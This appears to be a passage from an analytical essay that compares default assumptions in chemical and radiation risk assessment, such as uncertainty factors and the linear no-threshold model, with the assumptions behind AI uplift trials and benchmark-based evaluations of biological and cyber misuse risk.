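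The same report discussed defaults that assessors apply without stating them. For example, assessments often leave out chemicals that nobody has tested, which in practice treats their risk as zero, although no guideline classifies untested chemicals as safe. Similarly, EPA's cancer calculations largely treated everyone as equally susceptible, apart from an adjustment for exposure in childhood. The Council wanted EPA to replace these hidden assumptions with explicit ones. People cannot assemble evidence against an assumption they do not know about, and no rule specifies what evidence would displace it.

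In November 2025, EPA put online a guide to more mundane defaults, the values it uses to estimate workers' exposure to new chemicals and releases into the environment. AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025) gives as examples the type of container that carries a chemical and the amount left in equipment before cleaning. The National Law Review reported that EPA calls the guide "an evolving document" and has invited industry to send in data that would improve it. A company that knows a default is too pessimistic for its own factory thus has a reason to measure and share the real value.

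### Uncertainty factors

The simplest defaults are fixed numbers. For harms other than cancer, toxicologists usually assume that a substance is harmless below some dose. They take the highest dose at which a study found no harmful effect and divide it by uncertainty factors to allow for what the study could not show.

Suppose that rats show no harm at 50 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight per day. The first unknown is whether people are more sensitive than rats, so the assessor divides by 10. The second is how much people differ from one another, since children or the sick may be more sensitive than average, so the assessor divides by 10 again:

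50 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.5 milligrams per kilogram per day

For a person weighing 70 kilograms, that is 35 milligrams a day. EPA calls this a reference dose, a daily level at or below which it does not expect significant harm. The calculation does not give the probability of harm at 0.5 milligrams per kilogram or at 5. EPA multiplies the factors because people in general may be ten times as sensitive as rats, and some people may also be ten times as sensitive as the average person.

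Evidence can replace part of a factor. The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme splits the animal-to-human factor of 10 into a factor of 4 for differences in how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and a factor of 2.5 for differences in how tissues react to it. If measurements show that people and rats absorb and remove this chemical in the same way, the assessor replaces the 4 with 1 and divides by 2.5 and by 10, which raises the limit from 0.5 to 2 milligrams per kilogram. The default of 2.5 stays because nobody has measured the tissue reactions.

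The National Academies committee described the assumptions behind such limits as untested. Later researchers could at least compare the factor of 10 with results for chemicals studied in both animals and people. The factor is far too small for some substances. Thalidomide, for example, caused severe birth defects in people at doses far below those that caused none in rats.

### Defaults, estimates, priors and worst cases

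A default is one of several ways to fill the gap, and the choice among them changes the answer. Suppose one small study of the same chemical suggests that people are twice as sensitive to it as rats. The table shows how five analysts might handle the difference between rats and people. All five keep the second factor of 10 for differences among people. The figures are invented.

| What the analyst uses | Animal-to-human factor | Daily limit, in milligrams per kilogram |
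|---|---|---|
| A default | 10 | 0.5 |
| An estimate | 2 | 2.5 |
| A Bayesian prior, updated with the study | about 2.8 | about 1.8 |
| A worst case | 50 | 0.1 |
| An unstated assumption | 1 | 5 |

The estimate is a claim about this particular chemical, so a good analyst would attach a confidence interval to it. An assessor can use the default of 10 without making such a claim, even while believing that the true factor for this chemical is probably lower, because the agency has decided that weak evidence should not change the limit.

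A Bayesian prior is easy to confuse with a default because both exist before the data. The third analyst thought before the study that the factor was most likely around 4, and considers the study about as informative as that prior belief. Averaging 4 with the study's estimate of 2 on a logarithmic scale gives about 2.8. Each new piece of evidence shifts a prior in proportion to the strength of that evidence, whereas a default stays fixed until the evidence meets the standard for a departure, and then the evidence replaces it entirely. If the agency accepted the small study, the factor would drop from 10 to 2. A regulator could adopt a prior as its default, but it would still have to fix the prior in advance and say when an analyst may use a different one.

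The worst case is the largest factor the analyst considers possible. A default can be cautious without being that large, as thalidomide shows. Worst cases have no natural limit, because someone can usually imagine a more sensitive species or person.

The last analyst applies the rat result directly to people without mentioning the difference between the species. This amounts to a factor of 1, which gives the highest limit in the table, ten times the default. A reader of the assessment cannot tell whether the analyst had evidence for this factor or never considered the question.

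### Stating assumptions in AI evaluations

Evaluations of AI systems contain many assumptions of this last kind. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that developers should have to publish and defend them. They write that when evaluators fail to get a model to do a dangerous-looking task, developers infer that the model is probably safe to release. They identify three assumptions behind that inference for an existing model.

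The first assumption is that evaluators have considered every way in which the model could cause harm. To justify this for human attackers, evaluators would have to be at least as good as the attackers at finding such ways, which is hard when the attacker may be a state. The second is that the stand-in task is valid. A model's failure at this task shows that it is safe only if nobody could succeed at the real task without the skills the stand-in tests. The third is that evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

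There is good evidence that the third can fail. In a follow-up paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them after several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. This may be too strong for misuse by people, because evaluators then only need to draw out as much ability as an attacker could, which Barnett and Thiergart accept is possible in principle.

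Developers also use tests to predict whether a future model will be dangerous. They look for precursor capabilities, simpler skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. *Declare and Justify* lists seven further assumptions behind this approach:

1. evaluators have considered all the ways in which the next generation of models could cause harm;
2. the test tasks are a good measure of the precursor capabilities;
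3. a model cannot gain the dangerous capability without first having the precursors;
4. evaluators have drawn out the precursor capabilities in full;
5. the gap between precursor and danger is large enough, and tests frequent enough, to give a warning in time;
6. evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including better data and training methods as well as more computing power;
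7. forecasts based on all this are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify some of the ten assumptions, mainly where the danger is misuse by people. They see no way at present to justify several others, such as the third and fifth on this list. Under their proposal, outside experts would review the justifications, and regulators could stop development if the justifications were missing or inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability.

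Like the Red Book, this proposal requires openness, but it handles gaps in knowledge differently. A chemical assessor who does not know how people compare with rats divides by 10 and finishes the assessment. Under *Declare and Justify*, a developer that cannot justify an assumption may not use its tests to argue that the model is safe, and may have to stop work. A gap in knowledge therefore leads to an action, a decision the Red Book would leave to risk management. A regulator that wanted to continue despite the gap would need a standard assumption to use in the meantime, which the paper does not supply.

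A default of that kind for AI might read: "Assume that attackers gain at least as much from a model as the volunteers in a trial did, unless a trial with more representative users shows otherwise." This invented rule identifies a gap, fills it and specifies what evidence would displace the assumption. It has less scientific support than the factor of 10, because toxicologists have both animal and human data for some chemicals, while nobody has results for volunteers and attackers using the same model. Any default for this gap would be mostly a policy choice, at least at first.

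The field does not yet have an agreement like the one the four US agencies reached in 1979. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus and points out that most risk management standards for AI were written for systems with narrow uses, before today's general-purpose models. Newer documents such as STREAM and *Principles and Guidelines* deal mainly with how to run and report tests. Chemical safety began in much the same way. A 1959 guide by FDA scientists was mostly about testing methods, with a single chapter on interpreting the results.

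Developers have written down some assumptions that work like defaults, such as the baselines in the safety policies that the Frontier Model Forum compared in 2025. Each assumption belongs to a single company, and they differ. Suppose that 10 per cent of novices succeed at a task with a new model, 8 per cent with the online resources of 2023 and 4 per cent with the tools of 2021. A developer using the 2023 baseline would report a risk ratio of 1.25, and one using the 2021 baseline would report 2.5.

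## Extrapolating below what has been observed

The most disputed default in chemical and radiation regulation concerns doses too small to study. A typical cancer study tests a chemical on groups of about 50 animals at a few fairly high doses, while regulators often worry about a lifetime risk of one in a million. By the rule of three, researchers would need about 3 million animals to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case at that risk. Regulators instead use low-dose extrapolation, which means estimating an effect at doses far below those at which anyone has observed it.

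In uplift trials, novices in a well-equipped laboratory may succeed 5 or 10 per cent of the time, but the success rate in the general population could be hundreds of times lower.

### From the observed range to a low dose

Toxicologists work in two steps. First, they fit a curve to the results within the tested dose range and choose a point of departure, the lowest point on the curve that the data support well. With 50 animals per group, the point of departure is usually a dose that causes an extra risk of 1 to 10 per cent. Human studies are larger and can support a point below 1 per cent.

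Extra risk is the share of animals that develop a tumour because of the chemical, among those that would otherwise have had none. If 10 per cent of untreated animals and 19 per cent of treated ones develop tumours, the extra risk is (0.19 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 10 per cent.

The point of departure should be low enough to use what the data show about the lower end of the curve, but not so low that it depends more on the choice of curve than on the animal data. Assessors generally use the lower 95 per cent confidence limit on the dose instead of the best estimate, in case the chemical is more potent than the study suggests.

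The second step goes from the point of departure down to the doses that people actually receive. Suppose the point of departure is a 10 per cent extra risk at 5 units a day, and people receive 0.005 units, a thousand times less. Three simple models give very different answers:

- In a linear model, risk falls in proportion to dose: 0.10 × (0.005 / 5) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If the line continues all the way to zero, this is the linear no-threshold model.
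- In a squared model, risk falls with the square of the dose: 0.10 × (0.005 / 5)² = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million.
- In a threshold model, there is no extra risk below a certain dose. If the threshold is 1 unit, the extra risk at 0.005 units is zero.

| Model | Extra risk at 5 units | Extra risk at 2.5 units | Extra risk at 0.005 units | Cases among 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10% | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
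| Squared | 10% | 2.5% | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| Threshold at 1 unit, then a straight line | 10% | 3.75% | none | 0 |

All three models can fit the same observations. Suppose untreated animals never develop this tumour, and 2 of the 50 animals given 2.5 units do. The probability of exactly that result is 26 per cent under the linear model, 23 per cent under the squared model and 28 per cent under the threshold model. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about which model is right, although the linear and squared models' risk estimates differ a thousandfold at the dose that matters.

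Testing higher doses is of limited help. At 10 units the linear model predicts a 20 per cent extra risk and the squared model 40 per cent, and researchers could probably tell these apart in a study. But a curve that looks squared may have a small linear part. If the linear part accounts for a tenth of the risk at 5 units, the extra risk at 10 units is 38 per cent instead of 40, a difference too small for an ordinary animal study to detect. At 0.005 units the extra risk is about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times higher than in the purely squared model, and nearly all of it comes from the linear part.

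There is also a biological reason to expect a linear part. A chemical may add to a process that other exposures already drive. Suppose that risk rises with the square of total exposure, and that everyone already has the equivalent of 1 unit from other sources. A dose of 0.005 units moves a person from 1 unit to 1.005, where the curve is already rising. If 5 units of the chemical still add a risk of 10 per cent, 0.005 units add about 1 in 35,000.

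EPA uses a straight line for chemicals that damage DNA directly, and for chemicals to which people's exposure is already close to the levels that lead to cancer. For other chemicals it also uses a straight line by default, because it considers that assumption protective of health, unless there is enough evidence that the curve is not linear at low doses. In that case, it divides the point of departure by uncertainty factors. In the example, a straight line reaches a risk of one in a million at 0.00005 units. Dividing 5 units by a combined factor of 1,000 gives a limit of 0.005 units, which is a hundred times higher.

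Thresholds are hard to establish even where they make biological sense. The National Research Council noted in 2006 that toxicologists had not managed to define objective criteria for them, and that people's sensitivity varies too much to fix one threshold for everyone. A population can lack a clear threshold even if each person can tolerate some amount of a substance without harm. If tolerance varies widely, lowering the dose reduces the number of people harmed only gradually, and in a large population a few may have almost no tolerance.

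### The case for and against the linear no-threshold model

The best-known dispute over low doses concerns radiation. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations shape dose limits around the world, assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, with no safe level. *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model* (Wojcik and Zölzer, 2024) defends this assumption and describes the main objections to it.

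The biological argument is that a single particle or ray crossing a cell can damage DNA in several places close together. Cells often repair such clusters of damage incorrectly, which can cause a mutation and eventually cancer. At a lower dose, fewer particles or rays cross cells, but each one can do the same damage, so halving the dose should roughly halve the risk.

Some critics reply that normal metabolism constantly damages DNA and that cells are good at repairing it. Wojcik and Zölzer answer that radiation damage is more clustered than ordinary damage. They cite the United Nations committee that reviews radiation research, which concluded in 2021 that the known mechanisms imply no threshold at least down to 10 milligrays. The gray is the unit of absorbed radiation, and researchers usually call doses below 100 milligrays low.

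Studies of people suggest the same thing, with some gaps. One followed nearly a million children who had CT scans and found significantly more blood cancers among those who received 10 to 15 milligrays. *Updated Estimates of Radiation Risk for Cancer and Cardiovascular Disease* describes a pooled analysis of over 300,000 radiation workers as support for the linear model. Evidence from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan is more mixed. According to *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden*, an early analysis found a significant increase in solid cancers below 100 millisieverts (roughly equivalent to milligrays here). In a later one, the increase was significant only from 125 to 175 milligrays among women, and was not significant below 300 among men.

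Non-significant results are expected at these doses even if the linear model is right. As the dose falls, it causes fewer cancers, but the much larger number of cancers from other causes stays the same. The required sample therefore grows with the inverse square of the dose. If 1,000 people per group are enough to detect an effect at 1,000 milligrays, detecting one takes 100,000 per group at 100 milligrays and 10 million at 10.

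Some critics think the linear model overestimates the risk of small doses, because a small dose stimulates a cell's defences, so there is a threshold or even a health benefit. Experiments on this effect have given variable results, and the United Nations committee found no evidence in 1994 that any benefit outweighs the harm. Other critics think the model underestimates the risk, because irradiated cells can affect neighbours that the radiation missed. *Low-Dose radiation risk in medicine* reports a 2018 summary of the key low-dose studies, in which 17 per cent gave the linear model strong support, 21 per cent moderate support, 31 per cent weak to moderate support and 17 per cent no support, while 14 per cent were inconclusive. This count is a poor guide to who is right because it gives small and large studies equal weight, but it does show that researchers have reason to disagree.

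A more basic objection is that the model is unscientific because nobody has proved that very low doses cause harm. Wojcik and Zölzer reply that a hypothesis only needs to be testable, and that a large enough study could refute the model by finding no increase in harm where it predicts one. I think they are right in principle, but no study will ever be large enough to test the model at a thousandth of the dose from a CT scan.

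The evidence makes a threshold above a few tens of milligrays unlikely. Below about 10 milligrays, the linear model is mostly a default. The Commission calls it "a prudent judgement for public policy" and acknowledges that not everyone accepts it as biological truth. The dispute is political as well as scientific, because the model affects the cost of nuclear power and medical imaging.

### What "dose" could mean for AI

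To use any of these models for AI, an evaluator first has to decide what the dose is. The amount someone uses a system is the obvious candidate, because it has a true zero and asking half as many questions halves it, but the Active Site trial did not find a clear link between use and success. Hong and colleagues measured use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and participants' totals ranged from almost none to 1.4 million. They tested the link only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. The odds ratio was 1.39 for heavier use (95 per cent interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for uploading more images (0.59 to 1.52).

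Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against "a simple dose-response relationship". The evidence is weak because the first interval is consistent with a substantial benefit from heavier use. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. Someone who asks 50 questions because their cells keep dying would count as a heavy user with a poor result, even if every answer helped a little. To measure the effect of use properly, researchers would have to randomly assign participants different usage allowances.

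A second possible dose is the strength of the model, perhaps measured by its benchmark score. Developers care most about this dose because they want to know what the next model will do. But a model with half the score on a biology test does not necessarily give half the help, and a model that scores zero may still be useful. The dose may also change during a trial. Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended.

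The user's skill also affects the result, but it is closer to what toxicologists call susceptibility, because it is a trait of the person, not the exposure. In the Active Site trial, people in the internet group who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The benefit from AI did not differ detectably with reasoning ability or with previous experience in biology or AI, but with 153 people and one task, the trial could have detected only large differences.

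*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* mainly uses "dose" in a fourth sense, the long exposure of a whole population. One of its examples is a hiring system that consistently ranks certain candidates lower. A single ranking may do little damage, but the effect accumulates over many applications and many people. As with a persistent chemical, only some of those exposed come to harm, and it is nearly impossible to identify which ones. This sense is closest to the chemical meaning of dose, and a linear model might be a reasonable first guess for such harms. A linear model does not fit weapons well, because an attack depends on a few people succeeding at something difficult, and small amounts of help to everyone else do not add up to a weapon.

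### A tiny success rate in a very large population

The parallel works better if the low quantity is the success rate without AI. Suppose a trial finds that AI raises novices' success rate from 5 to 10 per cent. A government wants to use this result to estimate how many more of its 200 million adults could do the task with AI, regardless of whether they would want to. Without AI, only 0.01 per cent of them, or 20,000 people, could do it.

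The answer depends on which measure of the effect stays constant when the starting rate changes. If the risk ratio stays constant, the rate doubles again, to 0.02 per cent, and AI adds 20,000 capable people. If the risk difference stays constant, AI again adds 5 percentage points, or 10 million people.

| Measure that stays constant | Value in the trial | Success rate with AI among the 200 million | Capable people added |
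|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 2 | 0.02% | 20,000 |
| Odds ratio | 2.11 | 0.021% | about 22,000 |
| Risk difference | 5 points | 5.01% | 10 million |
| Survival ratio | 0.947 | 5.27% | about 10.5 million |

The survival ratio is the share of people who fail with AI divided by the share who fail without it, here 90 per cent over 95 per cent. The name comes from medicine, where the outcome being measured is often death.

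A constant risk ratio works like the linear no-threshold model, with the starting rate in place of the dose. The benefit shrinks in proportion to the starting rate and reaches zero only when that rate is zero. The benefit could instead fall with the square of the starting rate, in which case AI would add only about 40 people. If novices needed some minimum ability before AI could help them, it might add none.

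Doctors face the same choice when they apply a trial's result to a patient whose risk differs from that of the participants. Huitfeldt (2022) points out in *Mindel C. Sheps* that the standard advice in medical references is to multiply the patient's baseline risk by the risk ratio. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this works. In its data, a blood pressure treatment multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 both in people with a 20 per cent baseline risk and in those with a 1.5 per cent one. The risk therefore fell by 8 percentage points in the first group but only 0.6 points in the second.

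Broader evidence suggests that ratios are usually steadier than risk differences. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, reanalysed 64,929 meta-analyses, each of which combines several medical studies of the same question. They estimated how much of the variation between studies was due to real differences rather than chance. That share was higher for risk differences than for ratios in about 40 per cent of the meta-analyses, and lower in only 10 to 15 per cent. Zhao and colleagues call this supporting evidence and warn that their measure may be inaccurate for rare events. An event with a starting rate of 0.01 per cent is rare, and that rate is 500 times lower than the rate in the trial, so their finding offers only limited reassurance here.

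Colnet and colleagues show that a risk difference can be easier than a ratio to carry over to a new population, because an analyst has to adjust only for the characteristics that change the size of the effect. With a ratio, the analyst may also have to adjust for everything else that affects the outcome. A ratio may be more convenient for reporting uplift, but it can still change from one population to the next.

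*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) argues that what stays constant between groups depends on how the effect comes about. Its example is penicillin, which causes a severe allergic reaction in some people. If the underlying allergy is equally common in two groups and unrelated to their other risks, the survival ratio will be the same in both. AI would work this way if it alone were enough to make a fixed share of people succeed, whatever else they lacked. That is hard to believe for laboratory work but more plausible for some cyberattacks, where the system can do the whole job itself.

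The risk ratio stays constant if AI instead supplies one of several things people need to succeed. Suppose everyone in the trial has a laboratory, 10 per cent have the aptitude to finish the task, and half of those could find the right method without AI. With AI they can all find it, so the success rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent. Outside the trial, aptitude and knowledge are just as common, but only 1 person in 500 has access to a laboratory. The success rate there is 0.01 per cent without AI and 0.02 per cent with it, so in a population of 200 million, AI adds 20,000 people who could finish the task.

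Now suppose that everybody outside the trial can get into a laboratory, but only 1 in 1,000 of the people with the aptitude could find the method without AI. The starting rate is again 0.01 per cent. This time AI supplies the missing method and raises the rate to 10 per cent, which adds about 20 million people. That is twice as many as a constant risk difference would predict, so assuming a constant risk difference does not give a worst-case estimate.

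An evaluator therefore needs to know why the starting rate is low. A constant ratio is a sensible assumption if people lack equipment and materials, but it could be badly wrong if they lack knowledge that the model has. This information serves the same purpose as evidence about how a chemical causes cancer. Huitfeldt and colleagues also assume that a treatment never has opposite effects on different people. That is doubtful for AI, because the models in the Active Site trial often suggested wrong DNA sequences and may have caused some people to fail who would otherwise have succeeded.

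### Why a trial cannot settle the choice

A trial could test these assumptions only by studying people whose starting rate is 0.01 per cent. The usual design does not allow this, because researchers provide a laboratory, materials and weeks of paid time, all of which raise the starting rate. They would have to recruit ordinary members of the public, give half of them an AI system, and leave them to find their own equipment and materials.

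If researchers could run such a trial, they could easily reject the constant risk difference. It predicts a success rate of about 5 per cent with AI, and by the rule of three, a trial of 60 people with no successes would be enough to exclude that rate. But ruling out 10 million successes would not show that the true number is 20,000. With no successes among 300 people, the rate could still be 1 per cent, or 2 million people. With none among 3,000, it could still be 0.1 per cent, or 200,000 people.

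By the standard formula, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that AI had doubled a rate of 0.01 per cent. That is some 3,000 times as many as Active Site had, and they would still be volunteers working on a stand-in. No feasible trial can therefore decide between the two assumptions for the population that matters. An evaluator who reports only one of the two figures has adopted a default and should say which one.

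### Where the parallel with chemicals fails

Chemical regulators extrapolate downward, while AI evaluators often need to extrapolate upward, from a model they have tested to a stronger one. In the chemical example, the linear model gives a higher risk than the squared model below 5 units, which is why regulators consider it cautious. Above 5 units it gives a lower risk. At 10 units, the linear model gives 20 per cent and the squared model gives 40 per cent. A developer who draws a straight line from today's model to next year's will therefore underestimate the risk if the true curve bends upward.

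Extrapolating downward also has a natural end point, because a dose of zero causes no extra risk. The only certain limit on extrapolating upward is that the success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. If 5 per cent succeed without AI, that allows a risk ratio of up to 20.

People also adapt to AI in ways that rats do not adapt to a chemical. Users learn which questions work, and an attacker who gets a refusal from one model can try another. Hong and colleagues expect novices to become better at getting useful help as they gain experience. Successes can also spread from person to person, unlike cancer, because someone who finds a working method can teach it to others. The number of capable people may therefore grow faster than you would expect from individual success rates.

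AI systems change quickly, and *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* acknowledges that minor changes to a model can affect its safety. Researchers still learn about low doses of radiation from people exposed in 1945, because the physics has not changed. But when Hong and colleagues published the Active Site results in February 2026, they could already cite a newer system, built for biology, that makes fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, which was a weak point of the models in the trial.

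## The steps that no trial covers

Developers have often released newer models by the time researchers publish a trial. An evaluator assessing one of these usually has its benchmark scores and, at best, a trial in which volunteers used an older model on harmless tasks. To get from that evidence to a claim about an attack, evaluators make several assumptions, some of which probably overstate the danger and some of which probably understate it.

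### From a benchmark score to a person using the model

Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a regression, which is a formula fitted to past data:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift ratio from human trials, and each BM is the model's score on one benchmark. Each β is the change in predicted uplift when that score rises by one point. Evaluators would estimate the βs from older models that have both scores and trial results, then enter a new model's scores to predict its uplift. They would run a new human trial whenever the predicted uplift passed a set limit. The benchmarks would differ by field. For biology, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest combining graduate-level exams with a test of how reliably the model follows instructions. For cyberattacks, they suggest a coding test and hacking challenges.

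There are too few trials to fit such a formula. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI on harmful tasks. Four have no published sample size. Only five have a published figure for uplift, and these provide nine ratios, from 0.94 to 2.5. With eight benchmarks, the formula would fit nine ratios almost perfectly even if the benchmarks predicted nothing. A later list by Gupta and colleagues has 11 studies, but one had no control group and another only asked experts to score a model's answers.

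The studies also differ in ways the formula leaves out. Vaccaro and colleagues list Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a ratio of 2.1 in one trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, 1.5 in another, and 1.32 on a virology task. The model's benchmark scores don't change between trials, so no choice of weights can explain these differences. They must come from chance, the participants, the task or the scoring.

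New models also tend to score higher than any model in the past data. Suppose a model scoring 40 per cent on a benchmark had an uplift ratio of 1.3, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.8, and a model scoring 60 per cent had a ratio of 1.75, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.5. A straight line through the two estimates predicts a ratio of about 2.4 for a new model that scores 90 per cent. Lines through opposite ends of the two intervals predict anything from −0.2, which is impossible, to about 5. Any such line also predicts the same uplift for two successive models that both score 98 per cent, even if the newer one is much more helpful.

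In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight developers' biological tests for the research organisation Epoch AI and found that models were already close to a perfect score on most of the public benchmarks. The main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 per cent on the questions in their own specialities. Other benchmarks are further from real work. In one, the model has to find errors that the test's designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, although an attacker could download the correct version.

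Ho and Berg conclude that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. Benchmarks do not test manual skill or laboratory access, and the lack of either could still stop an attacker. Ho and Berg nevertheless largely supported Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

Human trials suggest that, for physical work with mid-2025 models, evaluators overstate uplift if they assume that gains on a computer carry over to the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues found that AI multiplied novices' odds of success on computer-based biology tasks by 4.16. In Active Site's laboratory trial, 6.6 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks. Applying the odds ratio to that rate gives a predicted success rate of about 23 per cent with AI, or 17 of 77 people, but only four succeeded.

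This may not stay true. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, from SecureBio, the organisation behind the virology test, warns that a model's usefulness can jump when its ability passes some unknown level. For example, programmers quickly took up AI coding agents once the agents were good enough for many real tasks. A straight-line formula fitted to earlier models would not predict such a jump.

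SecureBio proposes connecting trials to benchmarks through "correlates of uplift", a term adapted from vaccine research, where scientists estimate protection from immune measurements that are easier to obtain than infection rates. Evaluators would search a trial's records for the places where the model helped or failed the user, then write benchmark questions about them. For example, models often gave Active Site's participants wrong DNA sequences, so a benchmark could ask newer models to choose the right ones. If a model answered correctly, one known obstacle would be gone, but evaluators still wouldn't know how many more people would finish, because some would get stuck at the next step.

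Benchmarks are attractive mainly because they cost less than trials. According to SecureBio, developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a trial with enough participants. Researchers might repeat a large trial every year, but not for every new model.

### From the tested model to the next one, and to a determined user

A benchmark score is usually a lower bound on what a model can do, because it measures performance with one set of instructions, tools and computing power. A determined user can add web search or specialist software, give the model useful documents, or train it further on relevant data. Better tools and instructions have raised one model's success rate at exploiting software flaws from 5 to 71 per cent.

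More attempts can also help. If a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. The user benefits only if they can recognise the right answer, which is easier for a computer program, because they can run it, than for a laboratory protocol. The attempts may also not be independent. If the model lacks an essential fact, it will probably fail all ten times.

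A score is not always a lower bound, because a model that saw the questions in training may score too high. Evaluators guard against this by keeping some questions private.

Human trials have a similar problem, because users' skill limits what they get from a model. Active Site gave every participant four hours of general training in using AI and did not allow them to study the tasks outside the sessions. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another distinguished between how well people can use AI for a task today and how well they would use the same model a few years after its release. A trial measures the first, but a decision to release a model depends more on the second. Assuming that nobody would make more effort than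 a trial's participants therefore probably understates the danger.

Safeguards can cause the opposite error. The models in the Active Site trial ran without safety classifiers, so the trial may overstate the help available from a public version that refuses dangerous requests. Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that the same model had started refusing more often while the researchers were still designing their study, apparently after an update.

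Evidence on how uplift changes from one model to the next is limited. On a virology task in Vaccaro and colleagues' list, the uplift ratio was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. In one trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, it was 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. Newer models seem to help more, but the list contains no sample sizes for these results, and both were written tasks.

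If newer models help at least as much as older ones, a trial that finds clear uplift remains relevant after the model is superseded, but one that finds no clear uplift becomes less relevant with every release. Evaluators who cite a finding of no clear uplift when assessing the next model assume that nothing important has changed, and they probably understate the danger. A default could give these findings an expiry date, after which nobody could use them as evidence of safety without new tests.

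Better trials could replace some of these assumptions. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying the participants' training, the tools around the model, the computing power it uses and the time people have to learn. Researchers could also randomly assign people to an older or a newer model to measure the change directly. Developers would then have to keep fixed versions of their models available, as some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees requested.

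### From volunteers to attackers

Researchers who cannot recruit attackers usually assume that their volunteers gain as much from AI as an attacker would. In the Active Site trial, 81 per cent of participants were undergraduates and half studied a biological science. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. An attacker may be much more persistent, but may also be less educated, lack a laboratory and need to avoid attention.

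The differences between trial volunteers and real attackers affect the success rate in opposite directions, and their effect on uplift is even less clear. A more persistent person might get more out of the model, or might have found the answer online without it. Researchers could test part of this, though not the part that depends on wanting to cause harm, by randomly offering some volunteers a large bonus for success and checking whether AI helps them more than it helps the others.

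Evaluators also have to choose which kind of attacker the volunteers should represent. Developers' thresholds mostly concern people with limited scientific training, which makes the novice the default attacker. The usual argument for this choice is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would try to kill millions of people if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with a PhD in biology. An expert attacker would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same risk.

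Those who would rather study experts reply that experts benefit first because, unlike many novices, they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. By the time a model can guide a novice through a whole procedure, it may have been helping partly trained people overcome their particular obstacles for years. A threshold that requires proof of novice uplift would then give a late warning.

Past attackers also had more training than the default assumption implies. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The likely culprit in the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States was a senior researcher at an army biodefence laboratory. This suggests that, contrary to the assumption behind the head count, the intention to attack may not be equally common among novices and experts. But these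 attacks happened when only trained people could get very far, so they are weak evidence about who would try with a capable AI system.

The two arguments are compatible if they apply at different levels of AI ability. Suppose that all 300 novices try, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI, while experts have a 1 in 10 chance. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.003 from novices and 0.02 from experts. If AI doubles everyone's chances, it adds the same amounts again, so experts account for most of the extra risk. If AI instead raises the novices' chance to 1 in 1,000, it adds about 0.3 successful attacks from novices, while making every expert succeed would add only 0.18. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how experts could account for most of the added risk when AI helps modestly, and novices when it helps a great deal.

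SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have carried out an attack without AI. They are hard to study because their knowledge varies widely, so a small trial could easily put the more knowledgeable people in one group by chance. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each person does one task with AI and a similar task without it. Half would start with AI and half without, so that practice affected both conditions equally. It would still need pairs of tasks of about the same difficulty.

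### From separate harmless tasks to a whole attack

A trial's stand-in task may also be a poor guide to the harmful task it replaces. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing every task with 18 numbers, for features such as its complexity and the knowledge and equipment it requires, and using them to calculate how similar two tasks are. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to learn how similar a stand-in must be to predict the result on the harmful task. In a worked example, a harmless protein task has a similarity of 0.78 to planning the acquisition of dangerous materials, and the formula gives an 88 per cent chance that the stand-in is valid.

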